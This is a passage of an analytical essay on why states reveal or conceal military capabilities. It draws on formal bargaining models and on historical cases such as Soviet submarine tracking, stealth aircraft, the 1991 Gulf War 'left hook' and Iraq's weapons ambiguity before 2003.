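Green and Long give an American example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could apparently have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily, so the United States did not tell them about it. The secret may not have lasted, since East German intelligence evidently knew of the programme and the Soviets may have fixed their nuclear command system in the mid-1980s.

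The other example is from 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that the Soviet government was lying about it. This revealed that the Americans could listen to those conversations, but the United States had other sources of intelligence. Changing procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their Air Defence Forces were likely to resist such a major change. However, the release won a public argument and did not need to change anyone's estimate of who would win a war.

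Long thinks timing matters too. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make its opponent back down, but the opponent may repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. He therefore sees more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when doing so can influence what the rival builds. A settlement lottery with an enforced result would remove much of his worry about crises, because the loser could not reopen the dispute after repairing the weakness. The lottery would not help if B could make the repair in a few days, before agreeing to the draw.

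### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear ballistic missiles. In the 1960s the missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to sail fairly close to the American coast, and the US Navy was very good at tracking them. Washington could watch their movements for signs that the Soviets were preparing for a major war, a warning it could not easily get elsewhere. American officials also expected the Soviets to fix the problem if they learned of it, for instance by building quieter submarines. The Navy therefore kept its success secret. Many Western analysts continued to believe that such submarines were nearly impossible to find, a belief that Long and Green challenged in an earlier article.

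John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow, and his accomplices gave the secret away. The Soviets then built missiles with much longer ranges and kept their submarines in "bastions", waters near home where their own forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. Walker's spying may not fully explain the Soviet changes. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) attributes the retreat to better Western submarine hunting and to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence, which the longer-range missiles made easier to follow.

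Theft was a particularly bad way for this secret to come out, because Moscow learned about its weakness and began to fix it, while Washington took some time to work out what had happened. In the earlier example, suppose B has stolen the secret and adapted, so A's chance of winning has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. If A doesn't know this, it still demands odds of at least 0.7, and B offers at most 0.6. Again, no odds suit both, but now A has the wrong estimate.

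By the 1980s the United States could again threaten Soviet missile submarines, and this time its officials said so publicly, including in testimony to Congress. In April 1985 the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) reported that Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, thought the Soviets would probably keep these submarines under the Arctic ice. A commentary from the Naval Submarine League called his remarks about fighting in the Arctic "an open and major change" in American doctrine. Officials did not publish their methods. According to Long, they had also become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they learned a lot about American capabilities. A former policymaker told him and Green that the aim was to show Moscow that "the mountain" of American military and industrial power was too high to climb.

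Long considers the publicity fairly effective, but its effect is hard to separate from earlier events. The Soviets had already moved their submarines closer to home after Walker's disclosures. They also had good reason to expect an attack on the submarines. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from official American statements since 1970 that these submarines were targets. The officials could still add evidence that such an attack might succeed.

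American planners also saw a way to use Soviet fears. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) described a possible wartime plan to threaten Soviet missile submarines so that Soviet attack submarines would have to defend them. This would have helped the United States even if it sank few missile submarines.

The change between the 1960s and the 1980s supports Green and Long's account of when governments reveal secrets. The United States hid the capability when it expected the Soviets to counter it and publicised it when it expected their countermeasures to fail. The change is weaker evidence that revealing the capability helped the United States. American officials may also have been too confident, because the Soviets began deploying much quieter nuclear submarines in the mid-1980s.

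### Stealth: existence, performance and method

A state can reveal that a weapon exists without proving what it can do, or prove what it can do without explaining how it works. The United States did some of this with stealth aircraft, which are very hard for radar to detect.

Mahnken notes that *Aviation Week* reported the existence of the research in June 1975, within a year of the first studies. On 22 August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly", but the Pentagon did not disclose that it was building combat aircraft. The first of these, the F-117, flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983 at a remote base in Nevada. The Pentagon kept it secret until 10 November 1988 and displayed the B-2 stealth bomber twelve days later.

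The Soviets had less evidence of how well the aircraft performed. Test aircraft had flown against real Soviet radar equipment in the late 1970s and proved virtually undetectable, but Moscow did not have the results. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used the F-117 in a raid on Libya, but Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary, was reluctant to reveal it.

The United States worked hardest to hide how stealth worked. Green and Long describe an apparent deception campaign that began after French intelligence obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of what the KGB was collecting on Western technology. The Americans then knew what the Soviets were looking for and could plant false information. One of the campaign's chief architects at the CIA says, citing unclassified sources, that this included misleading material about stealth. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough to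 anticipate the threat and perhaps to focus their research, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. The deception may have helped prevent one, or the engineering may have been too difficult.

Each degree of disclosure affects the odds differently. The next table adds illustrative numbers for partial disclosure to the earlier example, in which war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

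| What B learns | A's chance of winning | B's estimate | Odds that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.40 | None |
| A's claim that the weapon exists | 0.78 | 0.50 | None |
| What the weapon can do | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| How the weapon works | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

If A demonstrates the weapon's performance and the two sides settle in the middle, A gets about 0.73, slightly more than the 0.70 it could expect from fighting with its secret intact. A does much worse if it explains the method. It also does much worse if it makes an announcement that B only half believes, because B starts looking for a countermeasure but doesn't improve its offer enough. B never offers more than its estimate plus 0.1, so disclosure can beat fighting in secret for A only if it raises that estimate above 0.6.

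The United States had unusually good information about how slowly the Soviet Union would respond to a revealed weapon, and so about the exposure loss. Between 1977 and 1985 Adolf Tolkachev, one of the chief designers at a Soviet radar bureau, spied for the Americans and could tell them how far Soviet radar research had got. An American intelligence estimate of August 1985 concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade.

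According to Mahnken, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the United States deployed the F-117 stealth aircraft, to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. The increase suggests that Moscow had raised its estimate of American strength, but not that it had become more willing to compromise. Green and Long say only that the partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

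Domestic politics also influenced the timing. Brown made his announcement during a presidential election campaign, partly to answer criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The programme would soon need a budget too large to hide easily. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Neither date is therefore good evidence that officials were calculating the effect on Moscow.

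### Making the Soviets spend money

Mahnken sees another reason to reveal a weapon, which is that a state may want to provoke its rival into developing an expensive countermeasure. His example is the B-1 bomber, which, unlike the stealth aircraft, was a public programme from the start. Reagan revived it in 1981, and it entered service in October 1986. It was designed to fly beneath the coverage of Soviet radar. Knowing this did not give the Soviets a cheap way to stop it, because they needed new missiles on the ground and interceptors whose radar could pick out a target below them.

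The Soviet Union was likely to pay for these because it had long spent heavily on air defence, about 15 per cent of its military budget even after intercontinental missiles arrived. In a 1987 report to Congress, which was paying for the bombers, Weinberger claimed that the American ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced Moscow to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence. Since this spending was already high before the B-1 existed, it is hard to tell how much of it was due to that aircraft.

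A weapon can provoke a response without entering service. The Soviets built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. Both systems were badly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that the United States did deploy. Mahnken warns that the same approach would be harder to use against China, which has a much stronger economy than the Soviet Union had.

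In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the United States went further and faked part of the evidence. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, it tried to hit a missile warhead with an interceptor. The programme's managers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had scored a hit. The first three interceptors missed so badly that the managers could not use the trick. For the fourth test, they removed the explosives but illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily. The interceptor hit the target, and officials reported a success.

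This was mostly bluffing, since the United States had little hidden strength to reveal. If the Soviets had discovered the deception, they would have had reason to doubt American claims about weapons that did work. That risk was one reason the Defense Department ended the programme. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously. But Dobrynin was describing their reaction to Reagan's statement, so his account is weak evidence that the rigged test affected them.

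Mahnken still suggests that the United States could hint at weapons that do not exist, to complicate an enemy's planning. That would make real disclosures less useful in bargaining. If B expects invented weapons, it will raise its estimate less when A reveals a real one, so A may suffer the exposure loss without getting acceptable odds.

### Copying, and the price of keeping quiet

In *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, Allison and Herzog also warned that a state that reveals a clandestine capability may help the technology spread. This can happen even when the rival cannot easily counter the weapon. The Soviets could not easily defend themselves against the B-1, but its development influenced their own Tu-160 bomber, which looks rather like it. Revealing a weapon that is hard to counter may therefore be safe in the current dispute but still make the rival stronger in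 the next one, and other states can copy the weapon too.

Partial disclosure reduces this danger, because a rival copying a weapon needs the method more than proof of performance. Some danger remains, because engineers who learn that a weapon works know at least that their own research can succeed.

Holmes also favours partial disclosure. He suggests that a navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away while keeping the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret. He adds that Green and Long leave out the military disadvantages of secrecy, since forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. The French kept it so secret that they had little chance to work out how to use it, and it had minimal effect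 in the Franco-Prussian War. An army that could train openly with a weapon might use it better, and so recover some of the military advantage it lost by revealing the weapon.

Holmes also points out that appearances affect a rival's estimate. He cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, whereas American ships stored better missiles inside their hulls. The Soviet navy could therefore impress observers more than the American navy, even though the American navy would probably have beaten it.

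### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, presents a more optimistic view of revealing weapons during a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published it in December 2024. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu built a formal model of an aggressor and a defender, each uncertain of the other's strength. The paper explains the model in words, without equations, and illustrates it mainly with hypothetical crises. It contains no results from war games or surveys, so readers cannot check how much the conclusions depend on particular assumptions.

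They find three situations in which a state should consider revealing a secret weapon. In the simplest, one side is much stronger than its rival realises. If China surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft, for example, the United States might reveal a new weapon instead of sending more forces, provided it was confident of its advantage and Chinese intelligence noticed the disclosure. Jensen and colleagues describe the American and Chinese positions on Taiwan as indivisible, so this case is close to the problem a settlement lottery is meant to solve.

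They also recommend disclosure when the two sides are about equally strong and the rival's leaders are taking unusual risks, perhaps because they fear losing power at home. A demonstration might make them reconsider. But leaders who take risks for domestic reasons may already have a good idea of their chances, so learning about another weapon might not stop them.

In the remaining situation, a war elsewhere has made a state look weak. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons to make up for its poor performance in Ukraine. A state in this position also has a strong reason to bluff, so its rivals should be sceptical. In March 2018, even before the full-scale invasion, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons with computer animations, which prove very little about whether the weapons work.

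Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a weapon can escalate a crisis or give the rival time to find a countermeasure, but they do not calculate how large that loss would have to be to make secrecy the better choice. The loss depends largely on how long the countermeasure would take. If the American estimate of 1985 was right, the United States could have demonstrated a stealth aircraft in a crisis that year and lost almost nothing in that dispute, even if Soviet engineers had started work on a countermeasure immediately. The loss would have come later, if Moscow had reopened the dispute in the 1990s.

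## The Gulf War of 1991: a plan kept secret

At Munfordville in 1862, the Confederates proved their strength by letting the Union commander, John Wilder, see their army, and they lost almost nothing by doing so. They wanted a quick result because a Union army was approaching fast, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Munfordville*. The 4,000 Union men surrendered.

Wilder's reason for going to look is less certain. In his memoir, published 46 years later and quoted by Lindsey, he demands proof. According to a roadside marker transcribed in the Historical Marker Database's *Battle of Munfordville*, he was unsure about the ethics of surrender and wanted advice from Simon Buckner, the Confederate general who showed him the guns. Buckner had surrendered a fort himself a few months earlier. In both versions, Wilder saw the army and then surrendered.

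Buckner lost nothing by this, since Wilder was already trapped. The British made a similarly safe disclosure while besieging Fort Niagara in 1759 by letting the French commander meet officers from a relief force they had just defeated. If proof is this easy, rivals should not have to fight over hidden strength. Lindsey argues that they still do because a state often can't show why it would win without showing where it will attack.

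### Direct and indirect attacks

In Lindsey's model, A attacks B by a direct or an indirect route. Both sides can judge A's chances of success on the direct route, but only A knows its chances on the indirect one. B guards one route without seeing which A has chosen.

Lindsey defines p as A's chance of winning when A attacks directly and B has guarded the indirect route, rather than as A's overall chance of winning. Both sides know p, because it reflects the general balance of forces. If B guards the route A attacks, this multiplies A's chance by a factor α between 0 and 1, so an α of 0.5 halves it. Surprise is therefore worth more when α is low.

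A's secret is how well its indirect route works, and A can be one of three types. A strong A has an indirect route that works as well against a prepared defender as the direct route does against an unprepared one. Lindsey's example is the United States in 1945, which could use the atomic bomb instead of invading Japan. American officials considered demonstrating the bomb first but decided against it, partly because Japan might have moved prisoners of war near the targets or massed its fighters against the bombers.

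If A is the middle type, its two routes are equally good, so it wants to attack wherever B is not expecting it. For example, the Allies landed in Normandy in 1944 because they thought the Germans would defend Calais more strongly, and because they could supply the landing through mobile harbours that the Germans did not know about. If A is weak, even an indirect attack that B ignores works no better than a direct attack that B has prepared for. In 1943 the Allies saw Sicily as their only reasonable target in the Mediterranean, but pretended to have an army ready to invade Greece, and the Germans sent some forces away from Sicily.

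To get A's chance on an unguarded indirect route, Lindsey multiplies p by 1/α for a strong A, by 1 for a middle A and by α for a weak one. If B has guarded the route, he multiplies by α again. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.4, α is 0.5 and war costs each side 0.08. A's chances of winning are then:

| A's attack | B guards the direct route | B guards the indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, any type | αp = 0.20 | p = 0.40 |
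| Indirect, strong A | p/α = 0.80 | p = 0.40 |
| Indirect, middle A | p = 0.40 | αp = 0.20 |
| Indirect, weak A | αp = 0.20 | α²p = 0.10 |

B first makes an offer. If A rejects it, A can either prove its type and settle, or go to war. The proof is free and B cannot doubt it. If A proves its type, the two sides evenly split what they save by avoiding war, so A's settlement equals its chance of beating an informed B.

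For a strong A that chance is 0.40, because it attacks indirectly and B guards that route. For a weak A it is 0.20, because it attacks directly and B expects that. A middle A can still surprise B after disclosing its type, because it can use either route. Each side then does best to pick a route at random, and A's chance is 0.30.

If A keeps quiet and fights, the outcome depends on B's guess. Suppose B guards the direct route 60 per cent of the time:

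| Type of A | Settlement after disclosing | Chance of winning in secret | Exposure loss | Value of fighting in secret | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.56 | Fights |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.24 | Discloses |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Either |

With an even split, disclosing benefits A if its exposure loss is less than 0.08, half the joint war costs. The strong A would lose 0.24. An informed B would never offer it more than 0.48, so it fights instead of disclosing, and the unravelling that free proof would be expected to cause never begins.

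### Why weak attackers fight too

A weak attacker can gain from fighting only if B wastes some of its defences on the indirect route, and B will do that only if some attackers are strong. Strong attackers also depend on weak ones, because if only strong types fought, B would always guard the indirect route and could not be surprised. In Lindsey's model, war therefore happens only if both strong and weak types are willing to fight.

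B's 60 per cent makes sense only if one attacker in three is strong. Suppose B initially thinks that A is weak with probability 0.60, middle with probability 0.35 and strong with probability 0.05. Every strong A fights, and so does one weak A in six, which makes the chance of war 15 per cent. When A attacks, B's estimate that A is strong rises from 5 per cent to 33 per cent. The attack is evidence of strength, but A is still twice as likely to be weak as strong. Fey and Ramsay had argued that a rational state would take an enemy's willingness to fight as a sign of strength and settle. In this model, an attack doesn't make B confident enough that A is strong to know which route to guard.

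A weak A fights because B overestimates it. If B knew A was weak, it would always guard the direct route, and A would take the 0.20 rather than fight for 0.12. In most bargaining models, a state that overestimates its rival only concedes more than it needs to. Lindsey shows that it may also put its troops in the wrong place, which can make an attack worthwhile for the rival. He calls this false pessimism. In Egypt in 1940, for example, the British placed dummy tanks and guns south of an Italian army. The Italians prepared for an attack from there, and a much smaller British force broke through in the north-west.

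B could rule out war by offering slightly more than 0.28 at the start. A weak A would reject that offer only if it expected B to guard the direct route less than 20 per cent of the time, and a strong A would fight only if it expected B to guard it more often than that. These expectations can't both be right, and war requires both types to fight. So B has to satisfy only the weakest attacker it might face, whereas in the usual risk-return trade-off it has to satisfy the strongest.

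B may still decide against the higher offer, because it gives every weak A 0.28 instead of 0.20, including the many that would have backed down anyway. With these numbers, the offer is worth making only if a strong A is at least an eighth as likely as a weak one. In the example it is a twelfth as likely, so B makes a token offer and takes the risk. Lindsey suggests this is why some wars start with hardly any negotiation. Stalin said the German attack in 1941 surprised him because Hitler had made no demands beforehand.

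War is most likely when surprise is fairly valuable but not overwhelming. If guarding the right route makes little difference, A gains little from secrecy and discloses, which in the example happens once α is above two-thirds. If surprise would be devastating, B fears war enough to make the higher offer. (The example covers little of this second case, because a strong A's chance of winning, p/α, would exceed 1 if α fell below 0.4.) The costs of war also matter. No type fights if each side would lose more than about 0.13, and the middle type sometimes fights too if each would lose less than 0.05.

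### What the coalition hid

Lindsey's main historical case is the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition army in Saudi Arabia. The United Nations set 15 January 1991 as the deadline for Iraq to withdraw. Iraq made no serious counteroffer, and shortly before the deadline its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused even to accept a letter from President Bush. In the model, the coalition is A and Iraq is B.

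The size of the coalition army was public, and the *New York Times* printed the troop figures. Iraqi leaders did not expect to defeat it, but they expected to inflict several thousand casualties, after which the Americans would negotiate. American planners agreed that a frontal assault on Kuwait would cause casualties on this scale, and estimated 2,000 dead and 8,000 wounded. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, had guidance that 10,000 casualties would be unacceptable.

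Schwarzkopf's staff chose a different plan, the "left hook", which sent armoured divisions through the desert west of Kuwait to get behind the Iraqi army. They expected between 3,000 and 5,000 casualties, which the White House would accept. The secret plan changed the expected losses more than it changed who would win, but Lindsey's model treats those losses as fixed and known to both sides. The model still fits if a coalition victory means recovering Kuwait with losses the Americans would accept.

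To keep Iraqi troops away from the desert, the coalition also pretended that it would land marines on the Kuwaiti coast. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the military invited journalists to landing exercises code-named Imminent Thunder and always mentioned a landing when discussing the war plan. The journalists knew it might be a feint. According to the Marine Corps history *Shattered Amphibious Dreams*, a landing would have been difficult and brought no clear benefit, but the threat of one diverted significant Iraqi forces. Iraq put more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches. After the war, the Los Angeles Times' *Feint and Fury* (1991) noted that a captured Iraqi model of the battlefield showed forces waiting for the landing.

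In the Gulf War, Iraq underestimated the coalition in the desert and overestimated its ability to attack from the sea. These mistakes reinforced each other, because the troops on the beaches could not also guard the desert. Lindsey presents the war as a case of false optimism, in which Iraq underestimated its enemy, but that describes only the first mistake.

### What the Iraqis suspected

Lindsey writes that the Iraqis apparently gave a flank attack a "vanishingly low probability". Bill Allison, a historian of the war, told Stars and Stripes (*Left hook deception hastened Gulf War's end*) that the Iraqis believed the feint completely. Captured Iraqi records suggest that their planners were more aware of the danger than these accounts imply. Woods (2008), in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, found that in November 1990 the Iraqi staffs in Kuwait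 expected the enemy to "use the indirect approach" and attack from unexpected directions. An Iraqi division's orders from August had already described a sweep up the Wadi al-Batin, a valley along Kuwait's western border. Brigadier General Ra'ad Hamdani recalled that at a Republican Guard conference he predicted such a sweep, while most of the other officers answered as though the enemy were Iran. Woods warns that hindsight may have influenced Hamdani's account.

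The real attack went much further west than the valley, and the Iraqis noticed signs of it. On 23 January, six days after the bombing began, the head of Iraqi military intelligence reported a large movement towards Rafha, a Saudi town almost 300 kilometres west of where the coalition had been gathering. He recommended more protection for the army's right wing and rear. But he still thought an attack on the central route to Kuwait City was most likely, and wondered whether the Americans had leaked their plans on purpose.

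This makes Iraq look more like B in the model, which guards the direct route most of the time but not always. It also casts doubt on the assumption that A can prove its secret without effort or loss. Lindsey argues that the Americans could have convinced Iraq with little more than a phone call. More than 80 per cent of their satellite navigation receivers were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought, and Iraq controlled the desert, so it could have driven a few vehicles across to see if it was passable. Those checks would have shown that the left hook was possible, but not that the coalition meant to do it. An intelligence service that suspected a true report was a trick might well have suspected the phone call too.

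### What disclosure would have cost

Disclosing the plan before the deadline could have done the coalition serious harm, because the Iraqi army could still move. In November, after the United States announced reinforcements, Iraq had moved seven more divisions into the area and changed its defence of Kuwait from a strong front line to one with more depth. If Iraq had learned of the left hook then, it could have fortified the western desert or at least stationed better troops there.

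Once the air war began, Iraq found it much harder to move troops. On 25 January it ordered a corps headquarters south to help guard a 1,200-kilometre stretch of border in the west. Coalition aircraft attacked that headquarters and at least one of its divisions more than 170 times before the ground war. Schwarzkopf said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have been "incapable of moving out to counter this move" even if he had known about it. The bombing record supports this claim, though a victorious general has reason to make it. The exposure loss probably fell quickly in the five weeks between the first air raids and the ground attack.

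In principle, the coalition could have waited until its divisions were in place, shown them to Iraq, and demanded a withdrawal without a ground battle. One reason not to was that it wanted more than a withdrawal. The Los Angeles Times' *Schwarzkopf’s War Plan Based on Deception* quoted the general as saying there was "a lot more purpose to this war" than driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. A senior Pentagon official acknowledged that the strategy aimed to crush the Iraqi military and keep it from attacking anyone for at least a decade. An agreement that let the Iraqi army go home intact would not have achieved that, however likely Iraq was to give up Kuwait.

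The coalition's type is also unclear. If the left hook would have beaten a prepared Iraqi army as easily as a frontal assault could beat an unprepared one, the coalition was strong, and the model explains why it kept the plan secret. If the left hook depended on surprise, the coalition was the middle type, which in the example discloses unless its losses from war would be small. Lindsey thinks the attack would have been much less likely to succeed if the Iraqi army had anticipated it, which points to the middle type. The model would then explain the secrecy only if American leaders expected their losses to be small compared with what they wanted from the war. They may have, since they considered several thousand casualties acceptable.

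### Whether Iraq would have settled

Woods reproduces some of the meetings in which Iraqi leaders discussed why they could face a war. Vice-President Taha Ramadan thought that fighting the Americans would be easier than fighting Iran had been, and that they could last only three years. Aziz told Saddam that if the Americans found out the battle would be long, "they would not attack". The left hook was a plan for a short war with tolerable losses, so proof of it would have contradicted the belief behind Iraq's confidence.

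Other parts of the same discussions suggest that proof might not have been enough. Izzat al-Duri, another of Saddam's deputies, already thought that the United States might drop nuclear bombs on two or three Iraqi cities, and he still wanted to fight. Saddam thought that a long resistance would discredit the Arab governments that had sided with the Americans. He hoped for this political victory, so a war could be worth something to him even if he lost Kuwait. A government like that may reject terms that we would expect it to accept based on p and c.

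The secret made a settlement harder. Iraq based its estimate of the coalition's chances largely on a frontal assault, which the Americans had rejected as too bloody, while the coalition based its own estimate on the left hook. But if this gap had been the only obstacle, Iraq might have made at least a poor offer. Instead, Iraq refused to discuss one, and the Americans had an interest in destroying its army, which suggests that each side wanted something from the war that a settlement over Kuwait would not provide.

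### Minorca in 1756

Lindsey uses his other case, the start of the Seven Years' War in Europe, to show false pessimism. In early 1756 Britain and France were already fighting in North America but had not declared war. France could attack Minorca, a British island in the Mediterranean, and both sides knew it would probably fall unless Britain sent reinforcements. The British also feared an invasion of England. Their intelligence reported "a vast number of flat-bottomed boats" ready to carry French troops, but the French had no troop transports in their Channel ports.

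France was therefore a weak A, with a direct route that both sides understood and an indirect one that it could not use. By January it had given up on invading England, but it kept up preparations on the Channel as a distraction. Britain brought over 8,000 German soldiers to defend the English coast, kept an unnecessarily strong fleet in the Channel, and sent a small squadron to the Mediterranean too late, and the French took Minorca. Lindsey finds no evidence that fear of an invasion made the British government more willing to compromise, although an ordinary bargaining model would predict that it did.

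The case supports the military half of his argument better than the diplomatic half. British fears clearly left Minorca exposed. Lindsey thinks Britain might well have avoided the war by sending a proper force there, but that force would have protected only the island. Britain and France would still have had their quarrel in North America, where people were already dying over it.

### Secret plans and secret armies

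A state that has secretly raised an army, and can prove it, may as well reveal the army once it is ready and take the better deal, because its rival would need time to raise more troops. But a rival that discovers a secret plan can counter it at once by moving troops it already has. China's hidden army in 1950 had the same weakness as a plan, since American aircraft could attack it as soon as they found it. Lindsey also thinks secret plans are more common than secret armies. He cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, in which nearly three-quarters of the surprises were about where the attack would come.

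This gives Lindsey an answer to Powell's point that hidden strength is a poor explanation for long wars. Each side soon learns from fighting how strong the other's army is. But new places to attack and new plans to hide keep emerging during a war, so each side can go on expecting to surprise the other even after they agree about the balance of forces.

In his model, only the attacker can have secrets, but in the Gulf both sides had them. When Iraq pulled tanks back from the front line in November, it replaced each one with a decoy. It also prepared trenches of oil to set alight, which Saddam's officers planned without written documents. Even if the coalition had revealed its plan, the two sides could still have disagreed about how well Iraq would fight.

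The model also allows only full disclosure or none. The coalition could have said only that it expected far fewer casualties than Iraq did, without explaining why, but Iraq would probably have dismissed this as a bluff. Demonstrating satellite navigation would have been more persuasive, but it would have drawn attention to the desert. Stealth aircraft were easier to reveal partly because the United States could show that they evaded radar without showing how. It is harder to prove that an attack will work without giving some idea of where it will come from.

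The remaining assumption is that the two sides always split the savings evenly after a disclosure. Lindsey reports that other divisions give the same general results, but the division matters in the worked example. If A could keep all the savings, a strong A would disclose and settle for 0.48, and war would return only if each side's war costs fell below about 0.07.

B could do even better by making a binding promise before A reveals anything. Suppose B promises 0.56 to any A that proves it is strong, and A expects B to guard the direct route 60 per cent of the time if A attacks. Then no type of A gains by fighting, and B keeps 0.44 against a strong A, compared with 0.28 from war. But once B has seen the plan and can guard the right route, fighting is worth 0.52 to B, so A has no reason to trust the promise unless something prevents B from breaking it.

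## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: ambiguity, inspections and the fear of exposure

The Gulf War left Saddam Hussein in power. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and admit inspectors. Trade sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. Twelve years later the United States invaded to end weapons programmes that Iraq had already stopped. China in 1950 and the coalition in 1991 had each hidden a strength, but Iraq obstructed inspectors who could have shown its enemies that it was weaker than they feared.

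Iraq is A and the United States is B. The prize is rule over Iraq, which Saddam and his opponents could not share. American leaders had little doubt that they would win an immediate war, but they worried about their odds a few years later if Iraq used the time to arm.

### Inspections and strikes

Before the Gulf War, Iraq had come very close to building a nuclear weapon, and the Americans had not noticed how close. Drawing on two official American inquiries, Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years after the war. UNSCOM, the UN commission that ran most of the inspections, learned of these only because Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family dispute.

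By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes. But it had just shown that it could hide weapons from inspectors for years, so its denials had little credibility. It continued to obstruct inspections, mostly at presidential palaces and sites belonging to the Special Security Office, which guarded Saddam. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

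American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but they did not expect much because Iraq was so good at concealment. Under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors back in November 2002. The inspectors had found no stockpiles when the invasion began in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that there were none, and that Saddam had planned to restart the programmes once the sanctions ended.

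### What Saddam wanted Iran and the United States to believe

According to the Survey Group, Saddam wanted the Americans to believe that Iraq had disarmed, so that the sanctions would end. He also wanted Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think that Iraq might still have chemical weapons. He could not easily do both, because a UN report that reassured Washington would also have shown Tehran that Iraq had disarmed.

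In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) modelled a country in this position. One adversary is inclined to attack if the country is weak, and the other if it is becoming strong. Hummel found that whether the country keeps both unsure of its strength depends on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is.

The evidence that Saddam was bluffing Iran is mixed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, quote an American study of the regime. According to that study, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, then "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. But Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studied Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, found no evidence that Saddam maintained doubt about his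 weapons to deter Iran, and ample evidence against it.

Saddam's account fits both views. In an FBI interview in June 2004, after his capture, he said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. He may have wanted Iran to believe he had weapons that did not exist. He may also have feared that inspectors would reveal where Iraq was easy to attack, which would have been a problem even if nobody believed he had the weapons. As a prisoner who might face trial, he also had reasons to describe himself as defending his country against Iran.

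### Why states make their arming unpredictable

In most of the models so far, one side starts out with a secret. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, by Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), neither state does. Each chooses how much to arm, then they bargain, and they fight if they fail to agree. Meirowitz and Sartori show that the states have reasons to keep each other uncertain about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war.

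Suppose only A can arm. Arming costs A 0.05 and raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1. B makes one final offer without seeing whether A has armed.

If B is sure that A has armed, it offers 0.6, the value of war to an armed A. But B cannot see A's weapons, so an unarmed A would get the same offer and save the 0.05 cost of arming. A therefore does not arm, and B no longer has a reason to offer 0.6. If B is sure that A has not armed, it offers 0.3. A can then do better by arming in secret, refusing the offer and fighting a war worth 0.6, which leaves it with 0.55 after paying for the weapons. So no peaceful equilibrium exists in which B is sure whether A has armed.

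The remaining possibility is that both sides are unpredictable. A arms three times in five, and B makes the low offer one time in six. They go to war when an armed A receives the low offer, which happens one time in ten.

If B can see perfectly whether A has armed, it offers 0.6 to an armed A and 0.3 to an unarmed one. A would now get a worse offer if it cut its forces, so it arms every time, instead of three times in five under secrecy, and the two sides settle. On average, each side does exactly as well as before, because A spends on extra weapons what the two sides save by avoiding war.

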